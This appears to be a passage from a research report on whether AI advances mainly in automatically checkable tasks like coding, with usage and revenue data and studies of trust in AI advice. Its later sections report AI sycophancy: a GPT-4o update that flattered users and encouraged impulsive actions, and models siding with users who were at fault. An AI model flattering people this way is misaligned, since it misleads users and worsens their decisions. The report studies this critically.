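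Questions of interpretation can remain open even when the facts are certain. Augustus's account of the civil wars that brought him to power never names Mark Antony, his greatest rival. A text search can confirm the omission instantly, but historians also want to know whether Augustus was belittling Antony, sparing Antony's surviving relatives or following a convention of such accounts, and how readers in a distant province would have understood it. Facts can rule out some explanations, such as one that depends on a misread word. If several remain, historians choose between them by how much each explains and how well it fits what they know of the period.

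### Will philosophy fall behind?

Philosophy has fewer checkable parts than history. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that AI will therefore advance technology faster than the thinking needed to use it well. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

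Dai argues that people understand fairly well how science tests its claims, but nobody has an equally good account of what makes a philosophical answer right, so developers don't know what to reward. They can reward arguments that people find convincing, but this may only produce more persuasive arguments. Meanwhile, new technology forces people to make decisions that depend on philosophy, such as what kind of long-run future to aim for. Dai thinks a solution may require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, that is so convincing that everyone agrees with it.

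METR's finding that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments fits this worry. Philosophy may also lag because companies can sell better code more easily than better ethics. That could change if philosophical confusion began to hold up work that companies care about, such as deciding how an AI system should behave when its users' values conflict.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, agrees that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable and calls this the biggest part of the challenge, but still sees reasons to think AI could do good philosophy. One reason for optimism is that some philosophical work is easier to check than to produce. Many philosophers long thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper describing two justified true beliefs that don't seem to be knowledge, and most philosophers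 soon accepted them as counterexamples. An AI that could find such counterexamples would be valuable even if it could never say what knowledge is. Philosophers still disagree about what knowledge is more than sixty years later, so finding errors quickly doesn't guarantee answers.

AI can also help without any verifier. A philosopher can use it to read a book in a language they don't know, or to find out whether someone made the same argument decades ago. The historians who used Aeneas also valued the parallels it found, though no answer key defined which ones were useful. Language models learned much of their skill at translation and summary from pretraining, before any RLVR. These uses weaken the claim that judgment-heavy fields are left without help. They don't fully answer Dai's concern about which kind of work speeds up more, because faster reading helps engineers too.

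There seems to be no estimate of how much AI has accelerated history or philosophy, and none that compares either with mathematics on the same scale. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics, the social sciences and the humanities. The studies of reproduction measured what agents can do, and the Aeneas study measured accuracy and confidence on 60 inscriptions. Publications would be easy to count, but a philosopher can write three times as many papers without understanding anything better. A more meaningful measure would require philosophers to agree on which questions they have made progress on.

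## Where AI is used and where the money goes

People other than historians and philosophers also ask AI questions that no program could grade. Practical advice is the most common use of ChatGPT, while programming, mathematics and data analysis together make up less than 5% of requests. Computing and money are distributed very differently from requests, because a coding agent can work for hours on a single request. Whether AI use and investment are concentrated in automatically checkable tasks therefore depends on whether they are measured by people, requests, computing or revenue.

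### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

In October 2026 OpenAI released 24 spreadsheets on how adults with individual accounts used ChatGPT between July 2024 and September 2026. A language model had sorted a million requests a month into 23 categories, which OpenAI grouped into seven topics. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all the spreadsheets. The table shows five of the topics. The figures for the information topic come from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026).

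| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Checkability can vary within a topic. Practical guidance, for example, includes advice on mending something, which the user can test the same afternoon, and advice on getting fit, which takes months to judge. Still, the most checkable topic in the table also shrank the most in relative terms.

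The number of requests for technical help can grow even as their share of all requests falls. If total requests had only tripled over the period, the number of technical requests would have stayed about the same. Many programmers have also moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sample excludes both Codex and company accounts, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures therefore probably understate business and technical use.

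OpenAI took its sorting instructions from a study that it published with academic economists in 2025. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up about 29% of use in that study, including about 10% for tutoring. Programming accounted for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Information seeking had reached 24% by mid-2025 in the study, but it is only 18.3% in the new data for June of that year. One possible reason is that the study took one message from each conversation, while the new release samples individual messages. A twenty-message tutoring session therefore counts far more than a one-line factual question in the new data, whereas the study counted them equally.

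Estimates of personal use vary even more. According to an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times, about 15% of conversations were requests for life advice, nearly half of them about conflicts with other people. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the document. "Life advice" is probably a much broader category than "relationships and personal reflection", and the 15% is a share of conversations rather than messages. Anthropic found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a million randomly chosen conversations with Claude.

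People often use Claude for coding. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from a week in February for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It matched the conversations to tasks in the US government's database of occupations. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude's consumer website. Anthropic separately classified conversations by purpose and found that 42% were personal and 12% were coursework.

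The June edition, the latest in the series, instead sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Anthropic (2026) found that explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Because the sorting method changed, the drop from 35% to a sixth in four months does not show that coding halved. If a programmer asks why a program crashes, the earlier method counts the task under a computing occupation, while the June method counts Claude's answer as an explanation. The June figures also cover Cowork, an agent for office work, but not Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

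### People, requests, computing and revenue

Coding's share rises steeply when computing is counted instead of people:

| What is counted | Size of coding |
|---|---|
| People | Codex had 5 million weekly users in mid-2026, while ChatGPT already had 700 million in 2025 |
| Requests | 4.6% on individual ChatGPT accounts, including mathematics and data analysis; 35% of conversations on Claude's website, including mathematics |
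| Computing | Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that OpenAI's business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 |
| Revenue | Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 |

The 5 million figure comes from The Next Web (2026) and the 64% figure from OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Both figures include some work other than coding, because about a fifth of Codex's users are not developers. Output tokens are a rough measure of computing, since a large model uses more computing per token than a small one. But these problems are too small to explain why a product with under 1% as many users as ChatGPT produces most of the text generated for business customers.

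The length of the work explains much more. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation took about a fifth of the median. Building one app used as many tokens as roughly fifteen explanations or more. These figures cover chat and Cowork, but not the long sessions in Claude Code.

Companies disclose little about revenue from coding. In February 2026, Anthropic reported annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion, including over $2.5 billion from Claude Code. Coding's real share must have been higher, because other companies also pay Anthropic to use Claude in their programming tools. OpenAI reported in 2026 that business customers provided more than 40% of its revenue and would probably provide as much as consumers by the end of the year. It named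 the code editor Cursor among those customers but gave no separate figure for coding.

Developers are also paying for more reinforcement learning environments, in which a model can practise a task and receive a score. An environment might be a software project with tests, or a copy of an office program in which an agent has to update a customer's record. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. This was planned spending, not an audited figure, and the report did not show how much would go to coding.

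Even a full breakdown of spending on training environments would be hard to use as evidence for the claim, because building an environment is what makes its task checkable. A company that builds one for handling insurance claims, for example, may be responding to demand from insurers, even though no program could grade that work before.

### Which departments use agents

Agents are now spreading outside engineering. Between February 2026 and OpenAI's report on how businesses use AI, the number of weekly Codex users at the company's business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering.

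Growth rates like these favour departments that started from almost nothing. If a company had 100 engineers and one lawyer using Codex in February, it would now have 500 engineers and 108 lawyers using it. Use among lawyers would have grown far faster, but the company would have gained 400 users in engineering and only 107 in legal. OpenAI's figures also cover only its own customers, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that agents are useful to everyone.

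The order of the departments still doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the claim. Sales and recruiting have results that someone can count, such as signed contracts and filled posts, but legal work, a standard example of work that requires judgment, grew fastest. Lawyers may be giving agents the more checkable parts of their work, such as finding every contract with a certain clause, but the published figures don't show what the lawyers asked for.

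Anthropic's June report measured delegation more directly, rating how many decisions users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Users left the fewest decisions to Claude in calculations, translations and short factual answers, and many more in apps, games and presentations. A sum has one right answer, so the low rating for calculations partly reflects how little there is to decide. But people also hand over much of the work on presentations, which have no test suite. They can look at the slides and ask for changes, which is a good enough check for many purposes.

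### Why coding leads

Checkability is one of several possible reasons for the lead in coding. The simplest alternative is that customers pay for coding tools. An hour of a programmer's time costs more than an hour of a tutor's, so a tool that saves it is worth more. In its March report, Anthropic found that people used Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 34% of tasks typical of software developers and 12% of those typical of tutors. On Claude's website, the use of Opus was 1.5 percentage points higher for each extra $10 in the hourly wage for a task. Among customers who build Claude into their own software, it was 2.8 points higher.

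Wages only partly explain differences in token use between occupations. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist may need only a quick answer about two medicines, while statistical work can involve large files and long calculations.

The availability of data could also be the cause. The Indian Express points out that the internet contains comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. Programmers, unlike plumbers, leave a detailed public record of their work on sites such as GitHub. As with AlphaFold, this explanation is hard to separate from checkability, because public software projects supply both the code and the tests.

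Programmers were also early users of AI. In Anthropic's April 2026 survey, about 30% of the Claude users who responded worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US employees. If early adoption were the main reason for coding's large share of use, that share should fall as other people join. It has fallen on both companies' consumer products, though the move to coding agents accounts for part of this. The newest Claude users in the February sample used it for personal matters in 44% of conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year before. Early adoption helps explain who uses the models, but it is a weaker explanation for why they became so good at code.

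AI companies also want models that code better for their own use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff put in six hours for every hour an employee worked. As agents spread, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Unlike the sales and contract work, coding speeds up the development of the next model, so a laboratory would have reason to improve its models' coding even if no customer paid for it.

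Since writing *Verifiability*, Karpathy has added a second reason for rapid progress in coding: businesses value it highly, so the laboratories assign more people to improving it. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes him comparing OpenAI's paid Codex, which can spend an hour reorganizing a whole code base, with ChatGPT's free voice mode, which he calls "slightly orphaned" and which fumbles very easy questions. Many of those questions have obvious right answers, so if the voice mode gets them wrong because OpenAI has neglected it, the problem isn't the lack of a verifier.

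Tasks that have some of these advantages but not others can help separate the causes. Mathematical results can be checked very reliably but have few paying customers, and AI now proves theorems that specialists had failed to prove. This supports the view that checkability explains competence, but counts against the claim that mass use follows, since hardly anyone needs a new theorem. Laboratories may still invest in mathematics for prestige, or because they expect the skill to carry over to other tasks.

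Law, by contrast, has high fees and plenty of text but few automatic checks. If legal agents became as reliable as coding agents without anyone building automatic checks for legal work, that would suggest that customers' money and available data matter more than such checks. Language models learned to translate before RLVR, which suggests that good data can sometimes be enough.

Better evidence would come from AI companies' budgets, but no company has published the figures needed. For each kind of task, researchers would need to know when a company began training on it, how many people the company assigned to it and how much it spent. They could then compare two kinds of work with similar wages and data, one of which gained a reliable grader a year before the other. If quality rose after the grader arrived, and use rose after that, checkability would be the likely cause. If use and spending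 rose first, the company was probably responding to demand.

Health may be an example of the second sequence. According to The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health*, OpenAI saw early that people wanted medical advice and promoted GPT-5 as particularly good at giving it. The company had also built HealthBench, which made medical answers easier to score.

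### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu had put a version of the checkability argument into a forecast before RLVR became common. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. His starting point was:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

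Acemoglu took about 20% of work to be exposed to AI and assumed that companies could profitably automate about 23% of that within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI in jobs such as writing and customer support suggested an average saving of 27% on labour costs. Labour is only a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was about 14.4%:

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

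He then argued that even this estimate was too high, because the experiments had tested what he called easy tasks. These have an observable outcome and a fairly simple connection between action and outcome. Hard tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success for a system to learn from. Treating a persistent cough is hard because many conditions can cause one and the patient might have recovered anyway. Acemoglu expected AI to learn such tasks mostly by imitating people, so it would save less. Allowing for this lowered his estimate to 0.53%.

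If, for illustration, a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them, the total gain would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 81% of the original estimate. That would lower 0.66% to 0.54%, very close to Acemoglu's figure. The distinction between easy and hard tasks matters less to his forecast than his assumption that AI would affect under 5% of the economy's tasks in a decade.

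Anthropic's forecasts are much higher. The company first estimated that broad adoption of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. In January 2026 it introduced measures of how often Claude succeeds (Anthropic, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that allowing for failures lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. It fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 after Anthropic also allowed for essential tasks that AI can't speed up.

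A gain of 0.7 percentage points a year adds up to about 7% over a decade, roughly ten times Acemoglu's total. The two measures differ, since labour productivity also rises when companies give workers more equipment, but this can't account for a gap that large. Anthropic considered broad adoption, while Acemoglu counted only the tasks he thought companies would find worth automating. Use has spread further than his 4.6% of tasks might suggest. By February 2026, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. But one recorded use of Claude for a task doesn't mean companies have automated it or saved money by doing so.

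Anthropic's estimate is also weak on hard tasks. Claude itself judged from the transcripts whether conversations had succeeded. A transcript often shows whether a program ran, but not whether advice on managing a difficult employee worked a month later. If Claude overrates success on tasks without observable outcomes, the estimate overstates the gains on the same tasks that Acemoglu worried about.

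His boundary has also moved since 2024, because developers can now use rubrics and judges that reason to train models on hard tasks without relying on imitation alone. These methods produce a score, but they don't supply the missing outcome.

### Testing whether a field is underserved

Complaints that AI neglects judgment-heavy work are hard to assess without a definition of "underserved". One testable definition is that a field is underserved if, relative to its need, AI is used less, receives less investment or works less well there than in other fields. A field can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, since millions of people may use a poor service because they have no alternative.

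An occupation's share of jobs is a crude measure of its need for AI. Computer and mathematical occupations have 4% of US jobs and roughly 30% of Claude's use, so their share of use is more than seven times their share of jobs. Management has 7% of the jobs and 4% of the sessions, a ratio of about 0.6, so by this measure it is underserved. Yet managers are keen users, making up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's survey, which suggests that they mostly use Claude for things other than managing. Employment also misses a great deal of need outside paid work, such as that of a lonely person or a struggling pupil.

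People often use AI for teaching. Tutoring made up about a tenth of ChatGPT use in the 2025 study, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) lists preparing teaching materials among the work people use the chatbot for. The case that teaching gets less investment is stronger, since users choose the most capable models far less often for tutoring than for programming. Anthropic suggests other explanations for this, such as that cheaper models already handle most school subjects well or that students are careful with their usage limits. The main gap in the evidence is how well AI teaches. A pupil who gets a correct answer to every homework question may learn less than one who struggles, and testing this requires an exam without AI months later.

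In social care, even use is difficult to measure. The seven topics used to classify ChatGPT conversations don't include it, so a care worker's report on a client would probably count as writing. Much of the job is also physical, and a chatbot couldn't help someone wash or dress even if a program could check the result. A fair test of whether checkability affects investment would look at the tasks a language model could do, such as writing care plans or helping to assess whether an elderly person can still live alone. Care workers' low pay would be a reason to expect little investment in these tasks even if programs could grade them perfectly. To attribute low investment to poor checkability, researchers would have to show that care receives less than equally low-paid work with clearer outcomes, such as data entry.

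Heavy use of AI for mental health may be a sign of unmet need. Anthropic found that conversations shift towards emotional support and medical questions at weekends, when many clinics are closed, though people also have more time for personal matters then. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT users often ask about their health because they can't see a doctor right away. Companies have started to invest in this area too. According to Infobae, OpenAI worked with mental health experts on a test of how new versions of ChatGPT answer difficult questions about relationships, after its own staff found that the chatbot's advice could make things worse. Whether AI helps people in distress is still an open question. Researchers could find out by offering a chatbot to a random half of the people on a therapy waiting list and comparing how the two halves are doing six months later.

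## Personal advice: trust carried over from coding and mathematics

Someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage may have spent the week using it to repair spreadsheets and explain their daughter's calculus homework. Because it did both well, they may conclude that it also has sensible views on whether to leave their husband or how to handle their savings or career. If many people think like this, success on checkable tasks leads them to rely on AI for judgment that its training may have neglected.

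### When one skill predicts another

Among people, the inference has some basis. Psychologists have found for more than a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. If *r* is the correlation between two abilities, the standard prediction is:

expected skill at advice = r × skill at mathematics

Suppose someone is two standard deviations above average at mathematics. If the correlation *r* between skill at mathematics and skill at giving marriage advice is 0.5, we should expect them to be one standard deviation above average at advice. If *r* is 0.1, we should expect only 0.2 standard deviations, which is barely better than average. These values of *r* are only illustrations, because we have no agreed measure of good marriage advice from which to calculate it.

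Some abilities of AI models rise together, since a larger pretrained model tends to be better at most things. But developers can train a model on mathematics until it is far better at that than at anything else, which makes its mathematical skill a weaker guide to its other abilities. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on mathematics did little to improve the conversation of a small model that could already follow instructions.

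The inference also suits some requests better than others. Suppose someone has £10,000 to invest for 30 years and asks about two funds, one growing by 5% a year and the other by 4% because of its higher fees. The first will be worth about £43,200 and the second about £32,400. A model that is good at mathematics should get this right, and anyone with a calculator can check it. But skill with compound interest is little evidence of good judgment about whether to invest the money or lend it to a brother in debt. That decision depends on how the brother has treated earlier loans and what a refusal would do to the family.

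### What people infer from right and wrong answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgments about where language models succeed. Respondents estimated the chance that a model would answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, literature and logic puzzles, and all had known answers.

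For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) summarize this pattern in *Human Learning about AI* by saying that people generalize, for example, from mathematics to physics but not to literature. This is evidence against the idea that one impressive proof makes people trust a chatbot about everything.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, and used it to simulate users of eight AI models. For each question, a model's score was:

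b if its answer was right, α × (1 − b) if its answer was wrong

Here *b* is the user's confidence that the model will be right, and α is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, while an α of 99 suits one who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached.

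GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the highest score at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about larger models when errors have serious consequences. But the best score at the 99% threshold, from the much weaker Alpaca, was only 0.392. The score at that threshold is almost the same as users' average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong, so users trusted GPT-4's mistakes only a percentage point or two more than Alpaca's. The score is also divided by the highest possible total. This removes nearly all the credit GPT-4 deserves for making fewer mistakes, so a cautious user could still have been better off with GPT-4.

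One of their examples is close to personal advice. Meta's model Llama 2 correctly answered that the philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy. Respondents who saw this answer became more confident that the model could tell which of two actions was clearly wrong: stabbing a man, or taking away a son's games for skipping school. The model answered that question incorrectly. Current models are very unlikely to make this mistake, but knowing what philosophers wrote about morality is still different from judging a particular case well.

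Dreyfuss and Raux studied human projection, their term for the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. Someone who assumes this will take success on a hard problem as a sign of great ability and failure on an easy one as a sign of incompetence. The researchers gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it did no worse on the problems people found hard than on those they found easy.

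In one study, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and another 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' predicted chance of success was 6.5 points lower for the person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. The correct adjustment for ChatGPT was about zero. By the same reasoning, if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, people who heard the news should think much more highly of its general ability, although the results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that the effect may extend only to subjects that seem related.

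In a second experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between handing a problem to a person or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and "typed" its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. This mistake was common but made fairly little difference to the results. With ten problems of each kind, choosing the AI for everything would give about 13.2 right answers instead of 14.4.

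### From one task to the next

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) came closer to testing whether trust carries over. In the study, 240 American adults used a simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about planning a day's travel and 90% about the content of pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and participants saw the correct answer after each one.

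Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 90% would start the grammar task with an estimate 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished with 50%. Participants then revised their estimates at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes.

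Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as an error. That seems too strict, since participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the three accuracies separately, and a real model's good result on one task is some evidence of how well it will do on others. The more worrying finding is that people corrected their starting estimates slowly even when they saw the right answer every time.

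None of the three tasks was personal advice. A direct test would show one randomly chosen group a model solving hard mathematics or coding problems, show another group nothing, and ask both how far they would follow the model's advice about a job offer. No such experiment has been found, so the claim that trust carries over from mathematics and coding to personal advice is still an extrapolation.

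Other research suggests that trust could be higher or lower than Biswas and colleagues found. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes studies in which people's trust in AI depended on different qualities in healthcare, finance and law, so they may judge an AI that gives advice by different standards than one that writes code. However, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people overestimated how closely GPT-4o's choices on a user's behalf would match those of an average person. Someone who makes this mistake may follow a recommendation because they assume it reflects priorities like their own.

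### Advice without feedback

Misplaced trust would do limited harm if it soon led to visible failures. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people never find out whether the advice was good. In their first two experiments, psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. For the first four questions, it defended only right answers with some students and only wrong ones with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

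In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, they did not. A third experiment randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, and made the last question one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence. The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer to the last question:

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
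|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident students, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident students, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Students' trust also started high, and they relied on the model less only when they saw it fail.

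Even without feedback, students had some ability to tell the model's true claims from its false ones. On the first question, before the model had any track record, students in the first two experiments accepted 84% of its true claims that contradicted them and 57% of its false ones. They had been confident about these questions, so they probably knew enough to notice some bad arguments. This advantage disappeared on the last question, where they had been unsure, and being unsure is often why people ask for advice.

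Jones and colleagues note that feedback on financial or career advice may arrive late and mix with many other influences, and that some interpersonal questions never get a clear answer. Code is easier to check because the user can run it. A person could therefore come to trust a model's code with good reason, extend some of that trust to its advice, and never get the evidence that would correct it. The experiments support each step separately, but they used students, short conversations and a model instructed to mislead. An ordinary chatbot gives a mixture of good and bad advice, and people may know more about their own marriage than these students knew about physics.

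### Training for approval

AI developers have the same difficulty as users. They can't wait to see whether a couple stays together, so they reward what they can observe soon after the conversation, such as whether the user liked the answer. A programmer who approves of some code may change their mind an hour later when it crashes, but someone who asks whether to quit their job can press the thumbs-up button long before they know how quitting turned out.

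According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

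Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". A simple sum shows how this can happen:

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user approval

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. If the user score has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer has the higher total when *w* is 0.2 (0.72 to 0.58), and the flattering one does when *w* is 0.5 (0.70 to 0.60). The totals are equal when *w* is 0.375. Above that, training favors the flattering answer, even though the frank one still scores higher on the main reward.

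The same kind of measurement misled OpenAI when it tested the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users had rated it well in trials against the old version. The testers had only an impression to set against plentiful, easily compared ratings. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger.

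OpenAI reversed the update quickly, which is evidence against a gradual, unnoticed decline. But users complained because the flattery was blatant. Milder flattery would be harder to notice, since each person sees only their own conversations and has no franker answers to compare them with.

### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the tests, which used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other readers had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51%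 of these cases.

Reddit votes don't establish who was right, and the readers had heard only one side. But the models had too, so that can't explain why they sided with the post's author so much more often than the readers did.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the effects on users. In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a less sycophantic model. In another, 804 people read an AI's reply to an invented dilemma and answered as if it were theirs. These are the differences that sycophancy made, on scales from 1 to 7:

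| | Reading a reply | Discussing one's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller, but in the same direction, when people had their own memories of the conflict. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects. Participants nevertheless rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would therefore make its advice worse at helping people mend relationships.

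Half a point on a seven-point scale is a modest change, and the researchers measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether anyone apologized. Some people may have been right to become surer of themselves, since the conflicts in the live experiment were deliberately ambiguous. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have had time to respond, so the rates of endorsement may not apply to newer models.

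Developers can check for some sycophancy in advice about a quarrel without knowing who is right. They could describe the quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side, and see whether it tells both people that they did nothing wrong. If the facts are the same in both versions, at least one of those answers must be mistaken or incomplete. This check would verify consistency, but it would not distinguish wise advice from consistently foolish advice.

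### Persuasion is easier to score

Persuasion is quick and cheap to measure. As Jones and colleagues explain, researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Hackenburg is at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

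Researchers compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. Its advantage came from producing more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching.

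Developers could reward persuasion by counting changed minds, but they have no such count for helping someone decide well, as in Christiano's example of helping Bob decide how to vote. A model may become persuasive even if nobody trains it to be, because knowing many facts helps with almost any task and also makes it easy to produce reasons for a choice. An undecided person will find it hard to resist an adviser who can give ten reasons in a few seconds, whether or not the choice is good.

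Jones and colleagues found that flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in the conversations they studied. In their fourth experiment, participants followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's advice 65% of the time.

### When AI advice helps

Persuasiveness can benefit the user when the advice is sound. Jones and colleagues cite research in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), which reviews research on human-like behaviour in AI, lists better mental health support and help keeping good habits among the benefits of such behaviour. Someone trying to stop smoking already knows the goal, so support can help even if the model has no special wisdom.

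People can also trust a useful adviser too little. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a parenting website's chatbot that gives advice vetted by people. Parents rated a large majority of its answers highly useful. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of the chatbot's failures. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. The others saw equally useless but stranger mistakes, like answering the same question with a recommendation for baby food.

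Parents' confidence in Dewey fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the understandable ones. Of the parents who saw the strange mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Few went on to use the chatbot (1.3% and 3.3%, respectively). Human projection can therefore make people trust AI advice too little as well as too much. A parent may give up a source that is usually right after seeing one absurd answer, or may trust a source that is often wrong about families because it produced a brilliant proof.

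Any judgment of AI advice also depends on what people would otherwise rely on. Cheng and colleagues compared models with professional columnists and the most popular replies on Reddit, which are probably better than the advice most people would get from those around them. Their experiments on users compared two versions of an AI, so they can't show whether people would have done better with a friend or with no advice. The British trial of medical decisions compared chatbots with people's normal sources and found no advantage for the chatbots, but it could make that comparison only because those decisions had agreed right answers.

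Friends may also flatter, and they aren't always available when someone needs to talk. But they often know the other person in a quarrel, or can ask them what happened. A chatbot usually has only the user's account, so even a model with no tendency to flatter would have to judge a marriage from one spouse's description.

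## Code reviewers, referees and graders: people who check AI's work

Someone who asks a chatbot about their marriage usually has to judge the answer alone, but companies can pay people to check AI's work. Software companies have long had programmers check each other's work, and a colleague normally reads a pull request (a proposed change to the code) before it goes into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a company that set out to double its output with AI.

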